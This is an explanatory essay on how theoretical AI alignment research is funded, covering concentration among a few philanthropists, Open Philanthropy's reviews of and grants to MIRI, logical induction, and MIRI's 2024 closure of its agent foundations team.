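# How theoretical AI alignment research is funded, and its dependence on a few philanthropists

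## What theoretical alignment research is and who could pay for it

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Most researchers in the field run experiments on existing models. Theoretical alignment research, the smaller part of the field, uses mathematics and philosophy to look for definitions, theorems or formal methods that would still hold for systems far more capable than today's. Two American nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), have produced much of the best-known work, alongside independent researchers. A handful of donors have paid for nearly all the theoretical research done outside universities and companies, so a change in one donor's opinion or wealth can decide whether a line of research continues.

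The case for theory is that experiments cannot reproduce the conditions that cause concern, such as a system cleverer than its examiners carrying out a long real-world task. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the research group Timaeus, wants principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in training will carry over to such tasks. Its founders hope to prove theorems that hold under stated assumptions about training, and to move practice closer to those assumptions. They do not expect to prove that a real neural network is safe. Theorists at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) discard an algorithm as soon as they can describe a plausible way for it to eventually fail. This lets them rule out many ideas on paper, though ARC concedes that it may also make them miss methods that exploit the structure of real models.

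### Two questions theorists ask

Agent foundations, which MIRI took up as its main programme in 2013, is the study of how an ideal reasoner should believe, decide, and trust its successors or copies. One problem is when a reasoner should trust a successor cleverer than itself. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant compare this to royal succession, where a ruler wants an heir to pursue the ruler's aims in situations the ruler will never see. The reasoner can't check its successor's decisions in advance, because if it could predict them in detail, it would already be as clever as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle. The reasoner therefore has to base its trust on something more abstract than predictions of specific actions.

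People do this all the time. A driver going to a new city plans the route and trusts her later self with the smaller decisions. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its makers could not foresee its moves, but they had good grounds for believing those moves were aimed at winning because they knew how it searched through possible games.

Formal theories of rationality have trouble reproducing this ordinary kind of trust. Standard decision theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and such a reasoner could work out its future self's whole policy beforehand. MIRI's researchers turned instead to agents that reason by proof, and ran into Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Write □P for "P is provable". The theorem is then

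□(□P → P) → □P,

or in words: a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can already prove P. A reasoner with blanket trust in its own proofs would accept the statement in quotation marks for every P, false ones included, and would end up proving all of them. Trusting a successor because it reasons by the same rules leads into the same contradiction. Trust without any such reason is consistent but unsafe, since an agent may put off a task for ever, each day confident that it will do the task later. When Demski and Garrabrant wrote, the positive results covered only limited agents, such as ones that settle for any outcome above a threshold.

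ARC asks whether one can estimate a neural network's behaviour without running it on every input. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a tester who feeds it random inputs may need about a billion of them to see the failure once. In general, a failure of probability p takes about 1/p random inputs to find, as *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out. Some probabilities can be estimated without sampling. For example, ten dice all land on six about once in sixty million throws, which one can calculate by multiplying ten one-sixths together, presuming that the dice do not influence each other. One would revise the estimate on finding evidence that they do, such as a magnet under the table. ARC calls estimates of this kind heuristic arguments. They are formal but weaker than proofs, and they are open to revision. *Formalizing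 the presumption of independence* (2022) set out the programme.

In May 2026 ARC had a result that a sceptic could check. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a simple network's average output from its weights alone, by tracking a statistical summary from layer to layer. They proved that, for a network of fixed depth with n units in each layer and for small enough errors, the method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², where sampling takes n²/ε². In tests at a width of 256 it beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of over 100. The theorem and these tests concern untrained networks with random weights, and it is not yet known whether the method extends to the large trained networks that people worry about.

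Other theorists use learning theory to study what a system will learn to do, given its data and training. Some work on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how a network's behaviour takes shape during training. Others use game theory to study how systems with different aims treat each other and the people around them. Still others apply complexity theory to oversight, studying whether a weak judge can check a much stronger system, for instance by having two systems debate.

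### Why the usual payers hold back

A published theorem is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to AI safety as a whole. A company that paid for a proof about oversight would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor, so it does better to let somebody else pay. A government can reason the same way, because foreigners would gain as much from the proof as its own taxpayers.

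This cannot be the full explanation, because number theory is also a public good and governments have long paid for it through universities. Alignment theory has other handicaps, including its distance from any product. When OpenAI announced a gift to outside researchers in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it said that laboratories like itself are best placed for work that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing. Conceptual and theoretical ideas, it said, "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". Resolution says more harshly that safety research at the companies has collapsed into too few bets, most of them purely empirical. Both had a reason to promote independent work, since OpenAI was announcing a gift and Resolution was recruiting. Still, a company and its critics agree on how the work is divided between laboratories and outside researchers.

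Few people can judge the results, either. A commenter in the forum thread *Alignment is almost exactly opposite of abstract math?* points out that a reader can verify the mathematics in an alignment paper and still be unsure whether it has anything to do with reality. For example, anyone with the training can check the proofs in the work on Löb's theorem, but MIRI itself thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and defended the model as the best one available. Judging whether that defence is good enough takes taste and experience, and a donor has to rely on someone else for both.

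Lack of time makes this worse. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) says that when advising on grants he had too little time to seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is an annual survey whose compilers spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of what they cover. Under these conditions, reputation and the opinion of whichever donor looked first count for a lot. Zvi also thinks that constantly having to make work legible to funders distorts it.

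The subject also has no natural home in a university. The question about successors is part logic, part decision theory and part computer science, and a hiring committee in any of the three could reasonably think it belongs in another department. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* addresses this by translating alignment into separate questions for separate disciplines. The approach seems to attract people, since the institute's first call for proposals drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Money and careful translation therefore seem able to partly fix the poor fit, but relevance would still be hard to judge.

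### The possible payers

That leaves four sources of money, none of them closed off entirely. Companies employ alignment researchers of their own and make occasional gifts; OpenAI's was $7.5 million, or £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million that the British government's Alignment Project had gathered by then. Universities pay salaries, which give a professor freedom to choose a topic but usually not the money for a team. Governments can pay for public goods out of taxes, and Britain has begun to do so. Philanthropists can act without a product, a discipline or a vote, and they came first. The main ones are these:

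- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of the money behind Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple have given away more than $4 billion, the largest share of it for global health.
- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where a panel of "recommenders" advises on applications. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, himself a recommender, put the 2026 round at $20 to $40 million.
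- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools money from many donors and makes small grants, often to individual researchers.
- The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, was a large donor for part of 2022, until the business collapsed.
- Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, offers grants for university research in AI and other fields, as TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) describes.

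New funders may soon join them. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) describes a platform on which donors share evaluators and split the cost of projects they all like, with about $20 million expected in its first round. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection covers all causes, and nobody knows how much of the money would reach theorists.

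The old money and the new are both tied to AI. Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021, and he and his wife have since moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) notes that Anthropic has since gone public and suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would reduce several donors' wealth at once.

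### Measuring dependence

Three numbers make it possible to compare one research group with another. The largest-funder share is the fraction of a group's income in a given period that comes from its biggest source. The effective number of funders also takes account of everyone else. If the funders' shares of income are s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, it is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

A hypothetical institute has three donors, who supply 70, 20 and 10 per cent of its income. The squares of these shares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.54. Dividing 1 by that sum gives about 1.9, so for practical purposes the institute has fewer than two funders. The same calculation gives exactly 3 for three equal donors and 1 for a single donor.

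Resolution is a real example of the minimum, an N of 1. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving as the sole initial funder, so the largest-funder share is 100 per cent. The founders say they want a mixture of sources later. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Berger called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", so even a very well-funded group can depend completely on one donor.

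Runway is how long a group's reserves would last at its current rate of spending if it had no new income. If the invented institute spends $2 million a year and has $1 million in the bank, its runway is six months. If only the 70 per cent donor leaves, the other two still give $600,000 a year, so the reserves cover a gap of $1.4 million a year and last between eight and nine months. A group with one donor and three years of reserves may well be safer than this institute with its three donors. Neither share-based measure accounts for donors who follow each other's advice or own the same stocks, so N is best read as an upper limit on the number of independent decisions that keep a group funded.

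The data behind these numbers are patchy. Funders' public grant lists are incomplete, and some donors stay anonymous. Zvi, for example, says that anonymous donors support his writing. American charities file an annual tax return, Form 990, but with the usual extension a return for 2025 may not be due until November 2026, and the public copy generally omits donors' names. Under fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives and administers money for a project that is not itself a charity, and the project's income is combined with the sponsor's in the sponsor's accounts. Announced sums also differ from money paid. For example, $52 million of Resolution's $160 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing. When a grant is for general support, the recipient may spend it on any of its work, so readers can't tell from the grant how much went to theory.

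Partial figures can still narrow the range of N. If we know only that one donor gave 70 per cent of a group's funding, N must lie between 1.7, if a single second donor gave the rest, and just over 2, if the rest came in many small gifts.

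## Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment of MIRI and the grants that followed

Until 2016, MIRI was funded mostly by individual donors. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which wrote about the dangers of AI and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. In 2015 it still had only three researchers, and its director, Nate Soares, asked donors to decide how fast it should grow. With $250,000, MIRI would hire one to three more researchers; with $500,000, it would build a core team of ten within a year; and with $6 million, it would start a second team to take a different approach to alignment (Soares, 2015). That summer 263 donors gave $631,957, enough for the team of ten.

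Large donors who would normally have matched other people's donations gave directly to this drive, so a few of the 263 donors probably supplied much of the money. This makes the average gift of about $2,400 misleading.

In 2015 MIRI took in about $1.6 million and spent $1.65 million. Two fundraisers brought in $960,000 of the income, other donations $467,000, and grants $167,000, or about a tenth. When Open Philanthropy reviewed its finances in 2016, MIRI had about $2.5 million in reserve, more than a year's spending. MIRI therefore did not need a large grant to survive, but one would determine how fast it grew.

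### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy's staff had been talking to MIRI for years, and those conversations helped persuade them to make AI risk one of their causes. They still found MIRI's research very hard to judge. In 2016 they ran a formal review to find out how much progress MIRI had made on agent foundations and how relevant that research was to AI risk.

MIRI supplied five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The other was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisors, might have collaborated on.

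The other three advisors were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisors read each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, existed only as a talk, and MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, heard it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, partly through many conversations with MIRI's staff. Finally, the advisors and the staff responsible for the grant met for a day to compare impressions.

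This was a lot of scrutiny for an institute with a budget of about $2 million. But the advisors had their own research preferences. All four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of safety problems in ordinary machine learning, and MIRI (2016) mentioned that Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund related work. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's research, perhaps because of his history with the institute. The eight outsiders had no obvious stake in the outcome, but they had little time to talk with MIRI.

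### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative, and some advisors thought a version of the agenda could be valuable if someone pursued it effectively.

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisors thought the output as a whole was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and that the same student would do substantially better with one. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

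The individual reviews are more mixed than this summary, because some reviewers admired work that they thought irrelevant. One of the five papers, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about a program that must approve each new version of itself. Löb's theorem rules out blanket trust in a successor with the same rules, so Fallenstein and Kumar let the program trust one that assumes slightly less. For example, a program that assumes ten extremely large sets exist can trust the proofs of a successor that assumes nine, which can trust one that assumes eight, and so on, in a chain of any finite length.

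The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) believed this was the first working demonstration of such a chain in a general-purpose proof system. The reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and noted that nobody had yet used the method to verify a real self-updating program. One advisor called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This advisor expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped, so the obstacle in the paper would seldom matter.

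*Inductive Coherence* fared worse. A reviewer explained its subject with the digits of π. Nobody can compute the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰, so the probability that it is a 7 should be about one in ten. Traditional probability theory assigns either 0 or 1, because the definition of π determines the digit. The paper gave a procedure whose probabilities respect the logical relations between statements and converge as it runs longer.

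One outside reviewer objected that the procedure takes doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. The reviewer also suspected that a user who stopped it early would have no general way to tell how far its estimate was from the final one. An advisor had a related worry that the procedure can assign certainty to a claim it has not proved, as long as it would correct the error with more computing. This matters for safety because a real system has to act after a finite amount of computing.

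### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, asked Soares to forecast them. Soares (2016) published his forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The table shows his odds for the outside reviewers beside each paper's reception.

| Paper | Soares's odds of "bad", "meh" and "good" | Reception |
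|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25%, 65%, 10% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20%, 60%, 20% | One outside reviewer found the results uninteresting, and the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35%, 57%, 8% | Reviewers thought the result unimportant |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40%, 35%, 25% | Very mixed |

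He was too pessimistic about the first paper and roughly right about the rest. MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, the reviews are weak evidence of the research's value. Suppose that valuable research of this kind would get a cool reception 80 per cent of the time, and worthless research 90 per cent. Someone who began with even odds that the work was valuable should then lower that probability only from 50 to 47 per cent after a cool reception.

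Those numbers are invented, and a group doing poor research would also have reason to make the same prediction. Lack of time can't explain Dewey's doubts either, since he had 100 hours. In the comments under MIRI's 2016 fundraising appeal, Soares wrote that Dewey's reaction had surprised him, because Dewey had worked with MIRI before and knew the field. Soares blamed his own explanations. Midway through the process, Dewey had written down what he understood so far, and Soares discovered that Dewey had understood many of his ideas quite differently from how he meant them.

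The two sides had also misunderstood each other about the papers. Soares regarded *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as halves of one result, and agreed with the reviewers that neither was compelling on its own. He had offered another paper, on the grain of truth problem, and thought there was a better than 40 per cent chance that outsiders would rate it "good". Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria for the review. The sample therefore probably understated how impressive MIRI's work could look to a computer scientist. This doesn't affect the other complaint, that the agenda was unlikely to help with AI systems built by deep learning.

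### A grant of $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about the research, and in September 2016 MIRI announced a one-year grant of $500,000.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI at all had little to do with the quality of the five papers. Its staff weren't confident in their verdict, since so few people could judge the work and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, liked it best. If they had underrated the work, they expected few other funders to pay for it. They credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was interested, and thought it was drawing new people into the field. MIRI had also recently started a second research programme,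 closer to machine learning, that might turn out better. A small part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy criticized MIRI for having little contact with academic research and almost no practical experience of machine learning. It also thought MIRI had put some mainstream researchers off alignment by discussing it undiplomatically.

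Given all this, the staff thought one could argue for anything between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and they chose the amount that would most accurately signal their attitude toward MIRI. It was about what they expected to give good academic researchers, though not the very best. This is an odd way to set a research budget, but it makes sense for a funder that expects other donors to treat its grants as endorsements.

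MIRI had expected $1.6 to $2 million in 2016 without the $500,000 grant, so the grant raised its expected income to between $2.1 and $2.5 million. If no other donor gave more, the largest funder provided 20 to 24 per cent of that total. Blake Borgeson, an individual donor, had recently given $300,000. If everyone else gave tiny amounts, the effective number of funders was around 15. The real figure was surely lower, because some of the other gifts were larger, but MIRI could still have lost any one of its known supporters without closing.

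The other donors then gave less than expected. Four days before its autumn fundraiser ended, MIRI had raised about $384,000, which Soares put at 35 to 60 per cent of what earlier drives would have suggested. The drive finished with $589,248 from 251 donors, against a target of $750,000, and gifts in November and December made up the shortfall. Based on these figures, everyone except Open Philanthropy had given roughly $1.4 million by 22 December, which puts Open Philanthropy's share nearer 26 per cent.

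Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI who commented at length under the appeal, suspected that the review had made enthusiastic donors less so, and suggested that some might have read the limited grant as an argument against further growth. Soares said he would be concerned if donors were leaving MIRI to Open Philanthropy or had taken its decision as advice to cut back. Nobody established which of these happened, if any did, and the comparison with 2015 is rough because MIRI chose to hold one fundraiser instead of two. But if the grant did reduce other donations, it was worth less than $500,000 to MIRI, and MIRI's donors, though many, were not fully independent of each other.

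### Logical induction

In autumn 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues released a paper called *Logical Induction*. The outside reviewers that year never saw this result, but it soon mattered more to MIRI's finances than the papers they read. It grew out of two of those papers, which Soares considered halves of one result. The method in *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relations. The method in *Asymptotic Convergence* respects patterns, so after seeing enough digits of π, it treats a distant digit as equally likely to be a 5 or a 3. MIRI's researchers found that the simplest ways of getting these two abilities were incompatible, and *Logical Induction* gave a way to have both.

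They imagined a stock market in mathematical statements:

1. Each day a theorem prover adds some new proofs to a growing list. Given enough time, it proves everything that its axioms allow.
2. For every statement φ there is a contract that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) for this contract. A price of 10 cents means that the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.1.
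3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently, which here means that the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. To value a trader's holdings, one considers every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with the proofs so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.
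5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices.

This one requirement forces the reasoner to respect logic. Suppose that it prices both φ and its negation at 45 cents. A trader can buy the pair for 90 cents, and since exactly one of the two is true, the pair is worth $1. The trader gains 10 cents without risk and can repeat the trade every day. Prices that left such an opening for ever would be exploitable, so in the long run

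Pₙ(φ) + Pₙ(¬φ) → 1,

where ¬φ is the negation of φ.

The same requirement makes the reasoner learn from patterns. Suppose it prices contracts of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, and one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sells it these contracts takes in 30 cents for each and pays out 10 cents on average, for a profit of 20 cents. The price has to approach 10 cents to prevent this exploitation, unless some efficient method can predict the digits better than chance. The reasoner can settle on that price long before the theorem prover reaches those digits.

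Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that such prices exist and that a computer can find them. Their algorithm goes through a list of all the traders, limits each one's losses, and combines their trades into one large trader. Because every trader must respond smoothly to changes in price, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that each day there are prices at which the large trader makes essentially no profit, however the open questions turn out, and the algorithm posts those prices.

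The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use. Soares had said of the earlier work that MIRI was looking for an ideal of good reasoning, not practical algorithms, so "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. The algorithm's guarantees also concern the long run, so the advisor's worry about what a system believes when it has to act applies here too.

### One enthusiastic review, then a committee

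In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. The annual amount was two and a half times the first grant and not far below the sum Open Philanthropy had refused a year before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the change largely to one very positive review of logical induction. The anonymous reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was rated highly by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work.

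Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made several other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. A donor looking for rare successes can reasonably act on one expert's enthusiasm even if most experts disagree, but that enthusiasm is a fragile basis for an institute's budget. If that reviewer had been too busy, MIRI might well have waited longer for the money or received less.

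Lewis had bet Carl Shulman, another participant in these debates, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research. Lewis conceded, and Shulman had him send the money to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget. In 2016 it had said it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. When it made the next general support grant in February 2019, it said only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The grant was $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, a committee's combined judgments set the amount.

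The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisors. As Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains, its members read material from several organisations, met to discuss them, and then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among them. A member could also leave part of the budget unspent. The grant to each organisation was the average of the members' figures. If m members propose v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₘ for one organisation, it receives

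(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m.

If the three members of a committee propose $2 million, $4 million and $9 million for an institute, averaging gives it $5 million. A majority vote would have settled on $4 million, since two of the three would support at least that much and only one would go higher. With averaging, a member who raises their figure by $3 million raises the grant by $1 million, so one enthusiast can always increase the grant and one sceptic can't block it. Open Philanthropy chose this method to leave room for individual judgment.

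Open Philanthropy said it needed a committee because it found it hard to decide how much each group should get, and because it felt it didn't understand the groups well enough to oversee them properly, given how much of their funding it supplied. It added that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations had been deeper than they were. Donors who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did may have been relying on an average of educated guesses.

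The largest grant, $7,703,750 over two years, followed in 2020. Again, the committee decided the sum and there was no new public assessment of the research. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, paid $6,243,750 of it, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. The remaining $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to support some of Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, but other funders covered Delo's part, so MIRI lost nothing. This is one advantage of getting money through a large intermediary.

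MIRI (2020) worked out how much it now depended on Open Philanthropy. It added the $1.06 million still due that year from the 2019 grant and spread the total over two years:

($7.70 million + $1.06 million) / 2 = $4.38 million a year.

This was roughly 60 per cent of the budgets MIRI predicted for 2020 and 2021, which implies planned spending of about $7.3 million a year, about four times its 2016 budget. Open Philanthropy alone was now giving more than the $3 to $4 million a year that Soares had said in 2016 would, with two years of reserves, let him stop spending time on fundraising.

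If MIRI's income matched its planned budgets, its effective number of funders was between 1.9 and 2.8. The lower figure assumes that a single donor gave the 40 per cent that did not come from Open Philanthropy, and the higher figure assumes that it all came in small gifts. MIRI's other sources included $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. MIRI had expected $600,000 from the Initiative. The $300,000 shortfall was about 4 per cent of a year's planned spending, while losing Open Philanthropy's money would have left more than half of that spending unfunded.

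The four general support grants totaled $14.6 million, and the last was made in 2020. It is unclear why they stopped. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022, soon after the last grant's two-year term ended, and handed its work to two of its own teams. By then MIRI had also received large gifts in cryptocurrency and needed the money less. Either change could explain why the grants ended, as could Open Philanthropy's doubts about the research, which it had held since 2016.

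## How MIRI came to close its agent foundations team

In May 2021 MIRI announced two gifts that together were worth more than Open Philanthropy's four general support grants combined. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor had donated 3,001 units of the cryptocurrency MKR, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. Then Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, unexpectedly gave cryptocurrency worth $4.4 million. Three years later, MIRI closed its agent foundations team with at least $5.6 million of this money still unspent.

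### Six years without a fundraiser

The anonymous donor limited how fast MIRI could use the larger gift. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). MIRI described both gifts as support for its research programme, but the only restriction it mentioned was on timing, so it could spend the money on something else if its plans changed.

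MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, so the two gifts alone could fund it for about three years. It held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) puts its net assets at $19.7 million at the end of 2023, six months before the team left. That was enough for three years at its 2024 rate of spending.

MIRI had planned to ask for donations again in late 2024 but decided it did not need to. Partly because its investments had done well, it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. New donations and grants in 2024 came to about $600,000, less than a tenth of what it spent, so no donor could have forced MIRI to close a team that year by withholding a gift.

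MIRI has not published what the team cost, but if it would have cost $1 million a year, MIRI could have kept it and still met its target of two years of reserves. Late in 2024, MIRI expected to spend up to $7 million in 2025. At that rate, $16 million would last a little over 27 months. Keeping the team would have raised spending to $8 million a year and shortened that to 24 months.

### How theory lost its place

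MIRI's leaders had begun to lose faith in their research before the gifts arrived. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort from agent foundations to a new alignment programme that involved much more engineering, and it kept most of that work private. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant to MIRI earlier that year. Donors had already found MIRI's published papers hard to judge, and they depended even more on what its leaders told them about the private research.

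Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and supported both the engineering programme and agent foundations on a smaller scale. Its leaders also became more pessimistic about everyone else's research, because they thought most of the field was working on problems other than the main difficulty or assuming that difficulty away. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

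In 2023 MIRI's expectations shifted again. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some MIRI staff had expected. That autumn MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away they thought artificial general intelligence was, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. The majority answered less than ten years, and the median was nine. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52.

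Most of these forecasts fell well within the 20 years that had worried Open Philanthropy's advisors in 2016, though MIRI still did not share the advisors' opinion of the mathematics.

Meanwhile, the public and politicians were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most-read page on the magazine's website for a week. In the US Senate, the majority leader opened a forum by asking the guests how likely AI was to cause a doomsday. MIRI had long considered an international agreement to stop AI development less likely than a technical solution. It now considered the agreement more likely, although it still thought both unlikely.

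Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the previous autumn, set out the resulting strategy in January 2024. MIRI's first priority would be to seek an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. Its second would be to support that effort by explaining the danger to a wide audience, and research would come third. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI chose this strategy because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about governments.

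In the January strategy, Bourgon wrote that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand its research team, and did not announce that the theorists would go. One colleague recorded a dissent, arguing that beyond the short term MIRI was better suited to research than to campaigning. This person wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks for safety standards, which regulators would need and few other groups could supply. Under that plan the theorists would have worked for the policy campaign. MIRI's leaders later considered giving the team a new focus, but they have not said whether it was this one.

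### The decision of June 2024

In June MIRI (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. Rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time, and they had turned to other priorities.

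The theorists had depended on these two people as much as on any donor. General support let MIRI's leaders pay for research that most outside experts doubted, and it also let them stop. A gift restricted to agent foundations would have protected the team better, but it would also have tied MIRI to the subject after its leaders had lost confidence in it.

The decision was slow. One of the theorists wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that dealing with the process, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of the time available for research in the first half of 2024.

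MIRI's senior leaders considered keeping the team, either by changing its focus or by making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with restricted funds. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop. Under sponsorship, MIRI could not have spent the theorists' money on its campaign. But the theorists would have had to find their own donors, so the burden on MIRI would have been mostly administrative. The announcement says only that parting ways "made the most sense".

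Other people offered better reasons. One supporter of the team drafted an open letter against the closure, then dropped it after talking to the researchers. This supporter now thought the researchers could raise money independently and choose their own agenda at a separate institution, while at MIRI they would be working for people who had little hope in their work. Another observer pointed out that a separate group might attract donors who disliked MIRI's politics, and that MIRI could be more controversial without harming the research. These are good arguments for a separate group, but fiscal sponsorship would also have given the researchers much of that independence, along with somewhere to receive grants from the first day.

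MIRI has since made a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $103,000 for the research of Sam Eisenstat, a former member of the team. The recipients were MIRI and Ashgro, a charity that sponsors many small projects. The next year SFF recommended $593,000, half of it through MIRI, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. At the end of 2025 MIRI held $192,911 that it could spend only on this programme. Whatever MIRI's objection to sponsoring the whole team was, it evidently did not rule out administering restricted money for agent foundations.

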